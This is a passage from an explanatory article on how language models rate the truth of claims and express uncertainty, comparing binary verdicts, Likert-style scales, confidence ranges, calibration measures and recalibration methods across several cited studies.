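Splitting a claim can also remove context. *CAAFC* (2026) discusses British prime minister Keir Starmer's claim about falling living standards. Full Fact had said it was unclear which period or measure he meant. A GPT model divided the claim into two parts, found evidence for both and reasoned that the whole claim was substantiated, but labelled it "unverifiable". Counting true parts would give the claim a perfect score even though his meaning was still unclear.

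Binary verdicts on individual claims can be less reliable when they reject a claim than when they accept one. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the researchers checked automatic labels on 300 claims from models' answers. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of the "supported" labels from one tool, VeriScore, but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" labels. At that rate, about one of the leaflet's three rejections would have been wrong. The researchers balanced the sample across labels, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

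Some partly true claims contain only one statement. "Eating carrots improves your eyesight" is true for some people, and the claim about Japan is off by one place, but binary verdicts would score each as either 0 or 1. The software could rewrite the carrot claim as two, one about people who lack vitamin A and one about everyone else, but it would then be judging claims the speaker never made.

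## What does a middle rating from a model mean?

A 3 out of 5 suits the carrot claim, which is true for some people and false for the rest. A 3 could also reflect unclear wording, weak or mixed evidence, or the model's lack of knowledge. But a model may give a 3 regardless of the claim because it tends to choose the middle of any scale. To check for this, researchers need items whose proper rating they already know.

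### A habit of avoiding the ends

Medical images provide good evidence that models can underuse the ends of a rating scale. In one test for cognitive impairment, patients draw a clock face, and clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on 597 of these drawings, about 100 for each score. An accurate rater would have used all six scores about equally often. The models used 0 and 5 too rarely and tended to give 1 to the worst drawings and 4 to the best.

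Any rater who makes mistakes will show some of this pattern, because an error on a drawing that deserves a 5 can only lower the score. But an image model trained specifically on clock drawings had almost the same average error as GPT-5 (0.65 points against 0.67), and its scores still followed the true distribution closely. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five for each score, did not get rid of the pattern, and neither did taking the medical terms out of the prompt.

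If models treat claims the same way, a rating of 2 may mean that the model cautiously judged a claim false, not that it found the claim partly true. But the habit depends on the task. In a study by Andrade and colleagues, models judging AI agents put most of their scores at the very top of one scale and hardly ever chose "uncertain".

### Stated grades for medical evidence

A model's stated rating may also be unrelated to what the scale is meant to measure. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested this with 45,134 short medical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had a grade of high, moderate, low or very low for the strength of their evidence. The collection includes 395 medical practices that were standard until a trial overturned them, most of which had strong apparent support.

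The study covered 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training, and four were trained in step-by-step reasoning. Tayebi Arasteh obtained two grades for each claim. One came from a linear probe trained to predict the grade from the model's internal state after the model read the claim. The other was the grade the model stated when asked to rate the evidence.

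AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that the probe's score for a given grade is higher for a randomly chosen claim with that grade than for a randomly chosen claim without it. Guessing gives 50 percent, and perfect separation gives 100 percent. Averaged over the four grades, the median model's probe reached 71.8 percent, and all 22 models' probes fell between 69.5 and 75.7 percent.

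The stated grades were much worse. The table gives medians for the models whose stated grades were usable. A rank correlation of 1 means two sets of grades put the claims in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Probe | Stated grade | Stated grade after eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 47.1% | 22.2% | 21.8% |
| Rank correlation with the reference grades | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

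Random guessing would get 25 percent of the grades right. On average, the stated grades were less accurate than the probe, by 25 percentage points without examples and 27 points with them. The comparison without examples excludes six of the 22 models because they gave the same grade to more than 80 percent of the claims or gave no readable grade for most of them.

The gap in accuracy overstates the difference between the probe and the models' stated grades. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5 percent, slightly more than the probe. The probe had learned how common each grade was from 14,425 other claims, and the models did not have this information. The rank correlations are a fairer comparison because always choosing the same grade does not produce a positive correlation. Unlike the models' stated grades, the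 probe's grades rose with the reference grades.

The reference grades are also doubtful. About 96 percent of them belong to claims from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of clinical trials. Each of these claims summarises one trial, and Tayebi Arasteh graded it by the trial's rank on the database's risk-of-bias score, with "moderate" for the top band, "low" for the middle and "very low" for the bottom. An expert who saw only a one-sentence finding could hardly have known that ranking either.

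The probe seems to have relied mostly on vocabulary. A classifier that used only the frequency of words and letter sequences reached an AUROC of 78.9 percent, and adding the models' internal states lowered this by 5.6 points on average. The probe also transferred poorly, scoring 52.0 percent when trained on two of the three grading systems and tested on the third, and a median of 58.0 percent on medical topics left out of its training. The models therefore don't appear to represent evidence strength in a general way that their answers fail to show.

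The models' stated grades carried almost no information about these reference grades, so a "moderate" from one of them would not have helped a doctor. Tayebi Arasteh did not test the largest proprietary models, or prompts designed to draw out better grades, so stronger systems may do better. Among the models tested, size didn't help. The two 70-billion-parameter models graded 11.7 and 17.3 percent of the claims correctly, both below the median.

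### Questions without an agreed answer

Another approach is to use questions for which a middle answer is defensible. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) drew on ten datasets to collect about 900 questions that have two possible answers and on which people disagree. The questions cover moral dilemmas, matters of taste, social customs, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems, such as "Are there parallel universes?"

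Five models took on three roles. As answerers, they could choose either side or a neutral option such as "debatable". As judges, they read short arguments for both sides, written by another copy of the same model, and either picked the better argument, with a tie allowed, or scored each one separately out of 10. As debaters, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy named a winner or declared a tie. The table shows how often each model was neutral on the 84 unsolved problems. For separate scores, "neutral" means both arguments got the same score.

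| Model | Answering | Scoring separately | Picking the better argument | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | 36% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 18% | 2% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 87% | 40% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 95% | 28% | 0% | 67% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 100% | 28% | 11% | 42% |

The same model could call a question debatable and then, as a judge, almost always prefer one side. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that neutral answers may be a facade. They observed that judges tended to say "no" when scientific results were mixed, for example on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections.

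But judging arguments differs from answering a question. Someone can find one essay on parallel universes better written without thinking the question is settled. The winning side also scored only 1.13 points higher on average, and the measure counts even a one-point difference as taking a stance.

Equal scores can mislead too. In a side experiment, Radharapu and colleagues replaced the arguments with single words such as "yes" and "no", and GPT-4o rated each one on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". For one set of moral stories, all 600 ratings were "very bad", so every pair tied. The study's definition counts this as perfect neutrality, but GPT-4o's explanations were about how short the answers were, and the ties had nothing to do with the moral questions.

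### Three questions instead of one

Because one number can mean so many things, a prompt can ask for separate ratings of how much of the claim is correct, how strong the evidence is, and how sure the model is of the first rating. A good output for "Eating carrots improves your eyesight" might look like this.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the claim is correct, from 1 (none) to 5 (all)? | 2 | It holds only for people who lack vitamin A |
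| How strong is the available evidence, from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong)? | 5 | The role of vitamin A in sight is well established |
| How sure are you of the first answer, from 0 to 100? | 80 | A 3 would also be defensible |

A model that knows nothing about Bissau might rate the claim that the city is in Congo 3 for correctness, 1 for evidence and 5 out of 100 for confidence. The correctness rating is close to the carrot claim's, but the evidence and confidence ratings show that someone should reword the carrot claim and look up where Bissau is.

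The prompt has to define each question, including whether "available evidence" means the evidence given to the model or all the evidence that exists. The distinction matters for the Bissau claim, which a map would settle at once. Mixed evidence needs a separate question, which worked fairly well for Xu.

Answers given in one reply may also influence one another. Sending each question as a separate request avoids this but costs more.

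Asking separate questions makes it clear what each rating means, but it doesn't make the ratings accurate. Tayebi Arasteh asked models specifically about evidence strength, and their answers were still uninformative. Each question therefore needs its own test, and evidence ratings need to be tested on claims whose evidence experts have graded.

### A range of probabilities

Even a question about confidence alone can mix two kinds of doubt. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that questions with several valid answers raised uncertainty scores even for correct answers. But ambiguous questions had lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers did, because the models answered one reading confidently.

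Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, ask models for a range instead of a single number. The lower end is the smallest probability the model considers plausible, and the upper end is the largest it considers defensible. They use the question of which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India as options. England and Wales hosted it together. A model that knows this might give each of them 0.5, but so might one that is guessing between the two. With ranges, the two models could look like this (the numbers are invented).

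| Model | England | Wales | 1 − sum of the lower ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that they shared it | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Is guessing | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.80 |

The last column shows Yang and colleagues' measure of ignorance across a set of answers. For a single answer, they use the width of its range, which is 0.10 for the first model and 0.80 for the second.

A different prompt measures ambiguity. The model sets a price for a bet on each answer that pays $1 if the answer is correct. The prices must add up to $1, and if they don't, the software repeats the prompt. Prices of 50 cents on both England and Wales mean that the question has two equally good answers. Ambiguity is measured as the entropy of the prices, which is 1 bit in this example. The same formula gives the information in a set of labels.

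Yang and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial task in which they controlled both kinds of doubt. GPT-5 mini saw examples of a rule that replaced each letter of a word with the one 13 places along the alphabet and then shifted the order of the letters, and it had to apply the rule to a new word. To create ambiguity, they randomly put some output letters in lower case, which no number of examples could explain. They varied the number of examples to control how much information the model had about the rule.

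With 80 examples, increasing the amount of random lower case raised both the single confidence-based score and the betting score but barely changed the range-based score. With the randomness fixed, adding examples reduced both the model's errors and the range-based score, while the single confidence-based score stayed high. In this setting, the range-based score responded mainly to ignorance and the betting score mainly to ambiguity, as intended.

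The results on real questions were less clear-cut. The table shows how well the two kinds of score separated right answers from wrong ones on unambiguous questions, measured by AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1. MMLU-Pro has difficult multiple-choice questions, and the other two datasets have questions that models answer in their own words.

| Questions | GPT-5, single number | GPT-5, range | Gemini 2.5 Pro, single number | Gemini 2.5 Pro, range |
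|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| MAQA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| AmbigQA | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Ranges helped Gemini 2.5 Pro by four to five points and made almost no difference for GPT-5. The betting prices were the best of four methods at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but scored only around 0.7. Asking the model directly for the probability that a question was ambiguous did worse on MAQA. Each test used 200 questions and five repetitions, so small differences mean little.

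These questions came with lists of possible answers, which a claim doesn't have. For the Bissau claim, a model could give the lowest and highest probability that the claim is true, and a range from 0.05 to 0.95 would indicate ignorance. For the claim about recording conversations in Illinois, the model would first have to identify that the answer depends on consent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture ambiguity that a model fails to recognise. A range also doesn't measure how true a claim is, so the correctness question is still needed.

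### Forcing a choice or allowing "cannot tell"

A middle rating can be a way to avoid judging the claim, so a forced choice between true and false is sometimes more informative. For example, a model that rates two claims 3 out of 5 may label one of them "true" more often than the other over repeated runs.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, provide some evidence for this from questions about values. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted, and ranked 16 values from each set of answers. When models could reply "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions but had to choose in the dilemmas, the rankings often agreed fairly well. The rank correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model was about 0.7. Allowing neutral replies in the dilemmas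 as well hid information that the forced choices had revealed. The correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, and some gave so many neutral replies that too few choices remained to rank the values.

The same study also shows a drawback of forcing models to choose. When they had to choose in the abstract questions as well, the correlation for the largest Llama model was only about 0.2. Letting that model decline to choose there removed weak preferences that had distorted its ranking. Forcing a model to answer "true" or "false" can likewise hide how weak its grounds for the answer are.

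An explicit "cannot tell" option, separate from the truth scale, works better than a midpoint because a 3 can then mean "partly true", and a model that lacks the means to judge can choose "cannot tell". Models also seem to give neutral answers more often when the prompt offers that option. When Radharapu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the unsolved problems without mentioning neutrality, 31 percent of its answers were neutral, compared with 80 percent when the prompt offered a neutral option. On a set of questions with conflicting evidence on the web, the figures were 31 and 85 percent.

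These increases don't show that GPT-4o used the option well. The collection contained only questions on which people disagree, so a model that answered "debatable" every time would have scored 100 percent. One question was whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and the researchers acknowledge that people may dispute whether such a question belongs there. A fair test would mix unsettled questions with settled ones. When Song and colleagues offered "Unanswerable" on questions that a model could answer, Qwen2.5 gave up many of its correct answers.

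Letting a model abstain may also leave its leaning unchanged. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Skip" or "Prefer not to answer" to tests of whether models favour some social groups over others. The models used the new options, but their measured preferences rarely moved by more than 5 percentage points. How often a model abstained also did not reliably indicate how strong its preferences were. If the same holds for claims, a model that is willing to say "cannot tell" may still be biased in its other verdicts.

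A prompt can first ask whether the available information is enough to judge the claim, and then ask whether the claim is more likely true or false, regardless of the first answer. A newsroom could send every claim marked "cannot tell" to a reviewer and use the true-or-false answers to decide which of those claims to check first.

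## Which format gives better-calibrated uncertainty?

A reviewer who checks only the claims a model marks as doubtful will miss any mistakes among the rest. Researchers therefore need ways to measure how well the marked claims match the model's mistakes.

### Three measures and ten claims

Suppose a model judges five true claims and five false ones, and misjudges one of each. Let p be the probability of truth that the software reads from the model's answer, and let z be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

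The Brier score is the average squared gap between the two. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − z)²

The software computes the expected calibration error by sorting the claims into groups with similar values of p. It finds the gap between each group's average p and its share of true claims, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in group b − average p in group b|

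AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher p than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half.

The table scores five ways in which the model could have answered.

| Answers | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" read as 1, "false" as 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The same, but the two errors at 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Correct verdicts at 0.75 or 0.25, errors still at 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
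| "True" read as 0.8, "false" as 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Every claim at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first row, each of the two errors adds 1 to the sum and the correct verdicts add nothing, so the Brier score is 2/10, or 0.2. If the model moves only the errors to 0.5, the score falls to (2 × 0.25)/10, or 0.05. If it instead hedges its eight correct verdicts and stays certain of its two errors, the score is (8 × 0.0625 + 2)/10, or 0.25. These last ratings express more doubt than the binary labels but score worse on all three measures, so a graded scale helps only if the model hedges on the verdicts it gets wrong.

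The fourth row uses the same binary labels as the first, but the software sets its confidence in each label according to the model's past accuracy. This removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score by 0.04. AUROC doesn't change, because all claims labeled "true" still get the same score.

A binary label can be perfectly calibrated once someone knows how often it is right. A graded answer can also distinguish less reliable verdicts from more reliable ones, which accounts for the larger drop from 0.16 to 0.05. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) recommends that systems acting on a model's confidence prioritize this ability over a low calibration error.

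### Numbers, words and repeated true-or-false verdicts

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) came close to comparing the two formats directly. The study asked several chatbots questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions, and measured their confidence in their own answers in several ways. One method had the model judge repeatedly whether its answer was true, and used the share of "true" verdicts as its confidence. Another had it state a probability. A third had it choose from phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", which resembles a Likert-style scale with a worded label at every point.

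Tian and colleagues first gave each phrase a numerical value based on a survey in which 123 people said what probability it suggested. They then tried replacing each value with the model's actual accuracy when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions. The table gives the calibration errors for GPT-3.5. Tian and colleagues describe a version of the measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the figures aren't comparable with those of other studies.

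| Source of the confidence | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "true" verdicts | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated probabilities for four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrases, values from the survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrases, values from the model's record | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Stated probabilities were better calibrated than repeated true-or-false verdicts on all three sets of questions. They were also a better guide to which answers to keep when the model could drop doubtful ones. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, helped further, perhaps because it made the model consider alternatives.

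Tian and colleagues concluded that models express confidence in numbers as well as or better than in words. The last row is consistent with this because its values came from labelled questions, and stated probabilities also improve with labelled data. A single fitted adjustment reduced the error for two guesses with probabilities to 0.115 on the misconceptions. The difference between the last two rows matters more for a Likert-style scale. The model chose the same phrases in both, but the calibration error on misconceptions fell by more than half when the phrases' values came from the model's accuracy on labelled questions instead of human intuition.

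These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models are several generations old. The order was similar in a later test of Qwen3, a 32-billion-parameter model, on four tasks such as labelling the sentiment of film reviews. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé report an average calibration error of 0.235 for the model's stated confidence and 0.296 when confidence was measured as the share of four repeated runs that gave the same label.

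### Confidence scales from 0–5 to 0–100

If stated numbers are useful, the next choice is the range of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six main models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two from Meta's Llama 4 series and two from the Qwen3 series. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, they rated their confidence in it as a whole number, from "no confidence at all" at the bottom of the scale to "absolute certainty" at the top. They did not rate claims made by others.

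On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 numbers, and its three most common values made up between 78.2 and 92.1 percent of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68 percent of the questions and was right on 79 percent of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85 percent of the time when it did. By the information measure used earlier, the answers carried 0.95 to 1.88 bits each, less than the 2.32 bits of an evenly used five-point scale.

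Dai and Wang then repeated the questions with shorter scales. To compare the results, they converted every number to a value from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest point on the scale and dividing by the scale's range. The table shows averages over the three sets of questions. The last two columns also include a seventh, smaller model.

| Scale | Calibration error | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
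| 0 to 5 | 0.14 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.12 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.10 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.12 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.13 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

For every model, the 0 to 20 scale did best and the 0 to 5 scale did worst on all three measures. The models' accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the differences come from the confidence ratings.

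Meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime") comes from psychology. In *Metacognition tracks sensitivity following involuntary shifts of visual attention*, people saw a tilted target, said whether it leaned clockwise or anticlockwise, and rated their confidence. Their skill at the task itself, d′, is calculated from the share of clockwise targets they called clockwise and the share of anticlockwise targets they called clockwise. Each share corresponds to a position on the normal curve, and d′ is the first position minus the second. With shares of 84 and 16 percent, the positions are about +1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.

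Meta-d′ is the d′ that would have produced the observed confidence ratings if the person had made perfect use of the available information when rating their confidence. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) is 0.75, meaning that the ratings reflected only some of the information behind the choices. Meta-d′ is compared with d′ because skill at the task limits how informative confidence can be. As *How to measure metacognition* explains, someone who guesses at random is right only by luck, so no confidence rating could separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

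Dai and Wang departed from this procedure by deriving both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. For each measure, they compared how often right and wrong answers received a rating above a cut point, and only the cut point differed. Their d′ therefore doesn't measure how well a model answers questions, and their M-ratio doesn't give the share of information that reached the ratings. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* adds that the ratio is undefined for open-ended questions, which would include the mathematics problems.

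Meta-d′ measures how well a high rating separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives a high rating to 60 percent of its right answers. With a meta-d′ of 1.51, the average on the 0–100 scale, it would also give one to about 10.4 percent of its wrong answers. That share would be 9.1 percent on the 0–20 scale and 13.9 percent on the 0–5 scale. Switching from 0–100 to 0–20 therefore helps slightly, while switching to 0–5 hurts by a larger amount.

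Part of the short scale's disadvantage may come from how ratings are converted to probabilities. Dai and Wang counted a rating as high if its converted value was above 0.9, or above 0.95 in a second version. On the scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 qualifies, because a 4 becomes 0.8. Calibration error also penalizes a model for underconfidence if it rates answers 4 out of 5 and 90 percent of them are right, although the scale has no value between 0.8 and 1. Setting each point's value from the model's past accuracy at that rating, as Tian and colleagues did with phrases, would remove that penalty.

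The study also had no two-option condition, so we can't tell whether "sure or unsure" would have done even worse. But it does show that models adapt poorly to unfamiliar ranges. When "no confidence at all" was 60 instead of 0, an answer of 90 meant a confidence of only 0.75, but the models still gave numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9 and 21 percent of answers were clearly outside the range.

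### What a handful of values costs

If a model uses only a few confidence values, a newsroom has few thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, the Qwen3 model used eight different values, and more than half of its verdicts had a confidence of exactly 95. A user could reach 97.9 percent accuracy on the remaining verdicts by discarding the least confident 23.6 percent. To reach 98 percent, the user had to raise the threshold to the next value the model had used and discard 39.7 percent.

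Merdjanovska and colleagues smoothed the numbers by applying the expected-rating method to the digits. If the model printed 95, they averaged the digits it could have printed in each place, weighted by probability. The eight values became 630, and the user could now reach 98 percent accuracy by discarding 28.1 percent of the verdicts. The smoother numbers ranked the verdicts better but were hardly more accurate as probabilities, since the calibration error averaged over the four tasks only fell from 0.235 to 0.234.

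When a model uses only a few values on a scale, the calibration error also becomes unstable, because most of the groups used to calculate it are nearly empty. For GPT-5.2's ratings from 0 to 100 on the academic questions, Dai and Wang got an error of 0.082 with groups of equal width and 0.051 with groups holding equal numbers of answers. On the scale from 0 to 20, the two methods gave 0.054 and 0.048. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between formats can therefore be smaller than the effect of the grouping method.

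### The same answer with a different score

Token probabilities avoid the preference for round numbers, but they depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect by holding fixed the question, the model's answer and whether that answer was judged correct. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets.

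Each model first gave a short answer and stated the probability that it was right. Kim and Kang then calculated the token probability of the same answer in different contexts. In the simplest, only the question and the word "Answer" came before it. In another, the model saw the full original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability. For answers of several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities.

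| Score | Average | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, plain question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated probability | Not applicable | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The two token scores had almost identical calibration errors, although the average score was nearly five times higher with the original prompt. The models mostly looked underconfident after the plain question and overconfident with the original prompt in all 20 combinations. Which context seemed better calibrated therefore depended on how often the model was right. The contexts differed clearly in AUROC, because the original prompt ranked the answers better every time.

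The context also changed which confidence measure performed better. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the token score had reliably lower calibration error than the stated probability in one context and reliably higher error in the other. AUROC showed the same kind of reversal in 8 combinations. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. A claim such as "token probabilities are better calibrated than stated confidence" therefore means little without the full prompt, and a cut point chosen under one prompt may not work under another.

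Tian and colleagues found that stated probabilities were better calibrated, but Kim and Kang found them worse on average. Kim and Kang used small models, and the two studies measured calibration differently, so the newer result doesn't establish that the earlier finding no longer holds.

### From a model's answers to other people's claims

A model that judges a claim rates a statement it did not write. Kim and Kang tested something close to this by replacing the model's answer with one they supplied. On average, the model gave the correct answer a stated probability only 0.056 higher than a plausible wrong answer. It gave the correct answer a lower probability in 22 percent of the pairs and the same probability in 46 percent. Wording had a larger effect. For trivia questions with several accepted forms of the answer, the model gave the standard form a probability 0.114 higher than the first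 listed alternative, though both were correct.

One reason may be that a model tends to rate whatever claim the prompt presents as likely true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate this with two questions about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. A model gives 90 percent confidence that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 90 percent that he was born in 1990. At least one of these numbers is far too high, since the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Anyone can run this check by asking about two incompatible claims, without knowing which is true.

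Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, score a claim without asking the model to judge it. They calculate how probable the claim's text is after a prompt that introduces a true statement and after one that introduces a false statement. The score is above one half if the text is more probable after the first prompt.

P(claim is true) = σ(log q₁ − log q₀ + log(π₁ / π₀))

Here q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities of the claim's text after the "true" and "false" prompts, and σ turns log-odds into a probability. π₁ and π₀ are the shares of true and false claims in the set being judged. In practice, the researchers divided the logarithms by the number of tokens and averaged over five pairs of prompts. The subtraction is meant to cancel influences unrelated to truth, such as rare words, because they lower both probabilities.

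If the difference between the logarithms is 0.7 and half of the claims are true, the last term is 0 and the result is 0.67. If only one claim in ten is true, the last term is −2.2 and the result falls to 0.18.

Srey and colleagues compared this score with the normalised P(True). They tested 12 model sizes of up to 14 billion parameters, each with and without chat training, on 48,680 simple statements in eight languages.

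| Score | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the two prompts | 0.241 | 0.115 | 0.689 |
| P(True) | 0.269 | 0.206 | 0.694 |

The new score was better calibrated than the other and about as good at separating true from false statements. Its Brier score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 0.5 would get, so neither score would be much use for deciding what to publish. The small models in the test make the averages worse, and results for English were better.

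The results by language show why a low calibration error needs a second measure. The error was lowest in Hindi and Thai, at about 0.06, and highest in English, at 0.16. But AUROC was 0.78 in English and only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. The models knew so little in Hindi and Thai that their scores stayed close to one half, which is well calibrated when half the statements are true.

The formula needs the share of true claims, which a newsroom rarely knows. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of true statements but kept assuming an even split, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4 in the most lopsided mix. With the correct share, the error fell to as low as 0.04. Their test also used short statements that are plainly true or false, so it provides no evidence about claims like the one about carrots, for which neither prompt is right.

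### Recalibrating ratings with a few labelled examples

The simple correction described earlier, which counts how many claims with known verdicts are true at each rating, requires estimating two shares for true-or-false labels and five for a five-point scale. If 20 such claims are spread evenly, each true-or-false label gets ten, and a true share of 80 percent has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Each rating on the five-point scale gets only four, which raises the standard error to 20 points. The five-point scale allows finer distinctions but needs more claims with known verdicts to make them reliable.

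Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, reduce this cost by assuming that a model's ratings go wrong in regular ways. Their method starts from the probabilities that a model gives to every point on a scale and corrects them with five parameters:

- The temperature softens probabilities that are too extreme.
- The offset moves all ratings up or down, for a model that is too generous or too harsh.
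- The gain stretches or compresses the scale.
- The concentration sets how far the probability spreads to neighbouring points.
- The strength sets how much to trust the model over the general frequency of each label.

Suppose a model is certain that a claim deserves a 4 out of 5, but tends to rate half a point too high. An offset of −0.5 centres the corrected rating on 3.5. If the spread is moderate, the strength is 0.9 and all five labels are equally common, the corrected probabilities would be 42 percent each for 3 and 4, 7 percent each for 2 and 5, and 2 percent for 1. The parameters in this example are invented. In practice, the method estimates them from the labelled examples and averages over the plausible values instead of using a single best guess.

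Adjusting the temperature alone can't make this correction, because it can lower the probability of a 4 but can't make a 3 more probable than a 4. With the clock drawings discussed above, the models made this kind of error by avoiding both ends of the scale.

Wang, Wang and Halgamuge had four small models predict reviewers' star ratings from product reviews and seven-point sentiment ratings for sentences from videos. Before correction, the models gave their preferred rating an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96. The main model, with 7 billion parameters, was right on 66 to 75 percent of the reviews and 32 percent of the video sentences.

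For music reviews, the raw output gave the correct rating a geometric mean probability of about 26 percent. With 20 labelled reviews, the temperature adjustment alone raised this to about 50 percent, and CORDIAL raised it to 62 percent. Across all models and tasks, CORDIAL did best among nine correction methods in 76 of 80 comparisons that used 5 to 100 labelled examples.

More flexible methods did better once they had several hundred labels or more. One with 30 parameters for a five-point scale first became clearly better at 500 to 1,000 labelled reviews. With 20 labels, it often reversed neighbouring ratings, so that a higher rating from the model led to a lower prediction. The five-parameter corrections can do that only in unusual cases.

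No one seems to have tested CORDIAL on the truth of claims. Star ratings are easier to predict from a review because the reviewer also chose the stars, whereas a fact-checker's verdict depends on facts outside the claim, which correcting the scale can't supply. Any correction also has to match the share of claims that are true. If a "true" label is right 80 percent of the time on a set with equal numbers of true and false claims, it will be right only about 31 percent of the time when one claim in ten is true and the model's error rates stay the same.

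### A set of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to uncertainty. Instead of attaching a number to one verdict, it returns every label that remains plausible, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For a 90 percent guarantee, it works like this:

1. Collect, say, 99 claims with known labels and have the model give a probability to every label.
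2. For each claim, subtract the probability of the correct label from 1. The result is large when the model was far from the right answer.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new claim, keep every label whose own result is no larger than that value.

If the 90th value is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 15 percent. Suppose a model judges the carrot claim on PolitiFact's scale and gives 2 percent to True, 10 to Mostly True, 35 to Half True, 30 to Mostly False, 18 to False and 5 to Pants on Fire. The set then contains Half True, Mostly False and False.

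The guarantee holds even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, because a poor model gets larger sets. But the new claims must resemble the labelled ones. The 90 percent is also an average over all claims, so a model could reach it by doing very well on easy claims and badly on hard ones.

With true-or-false labels, a prediction set can contain only "true", "false" or both, and a set with both means the model can't tell. A model that is right on 70 percent of claims and can't distinguish its errors from its successes would have to return both labels for at least two thirds of the claims to include the correct label 90 percent of the time. Graded labels make the sets more informative. A set containing Half True and Mostly False means the model is slightly unsure about the degree of truth, while a set running from True to False means it doesn't know.

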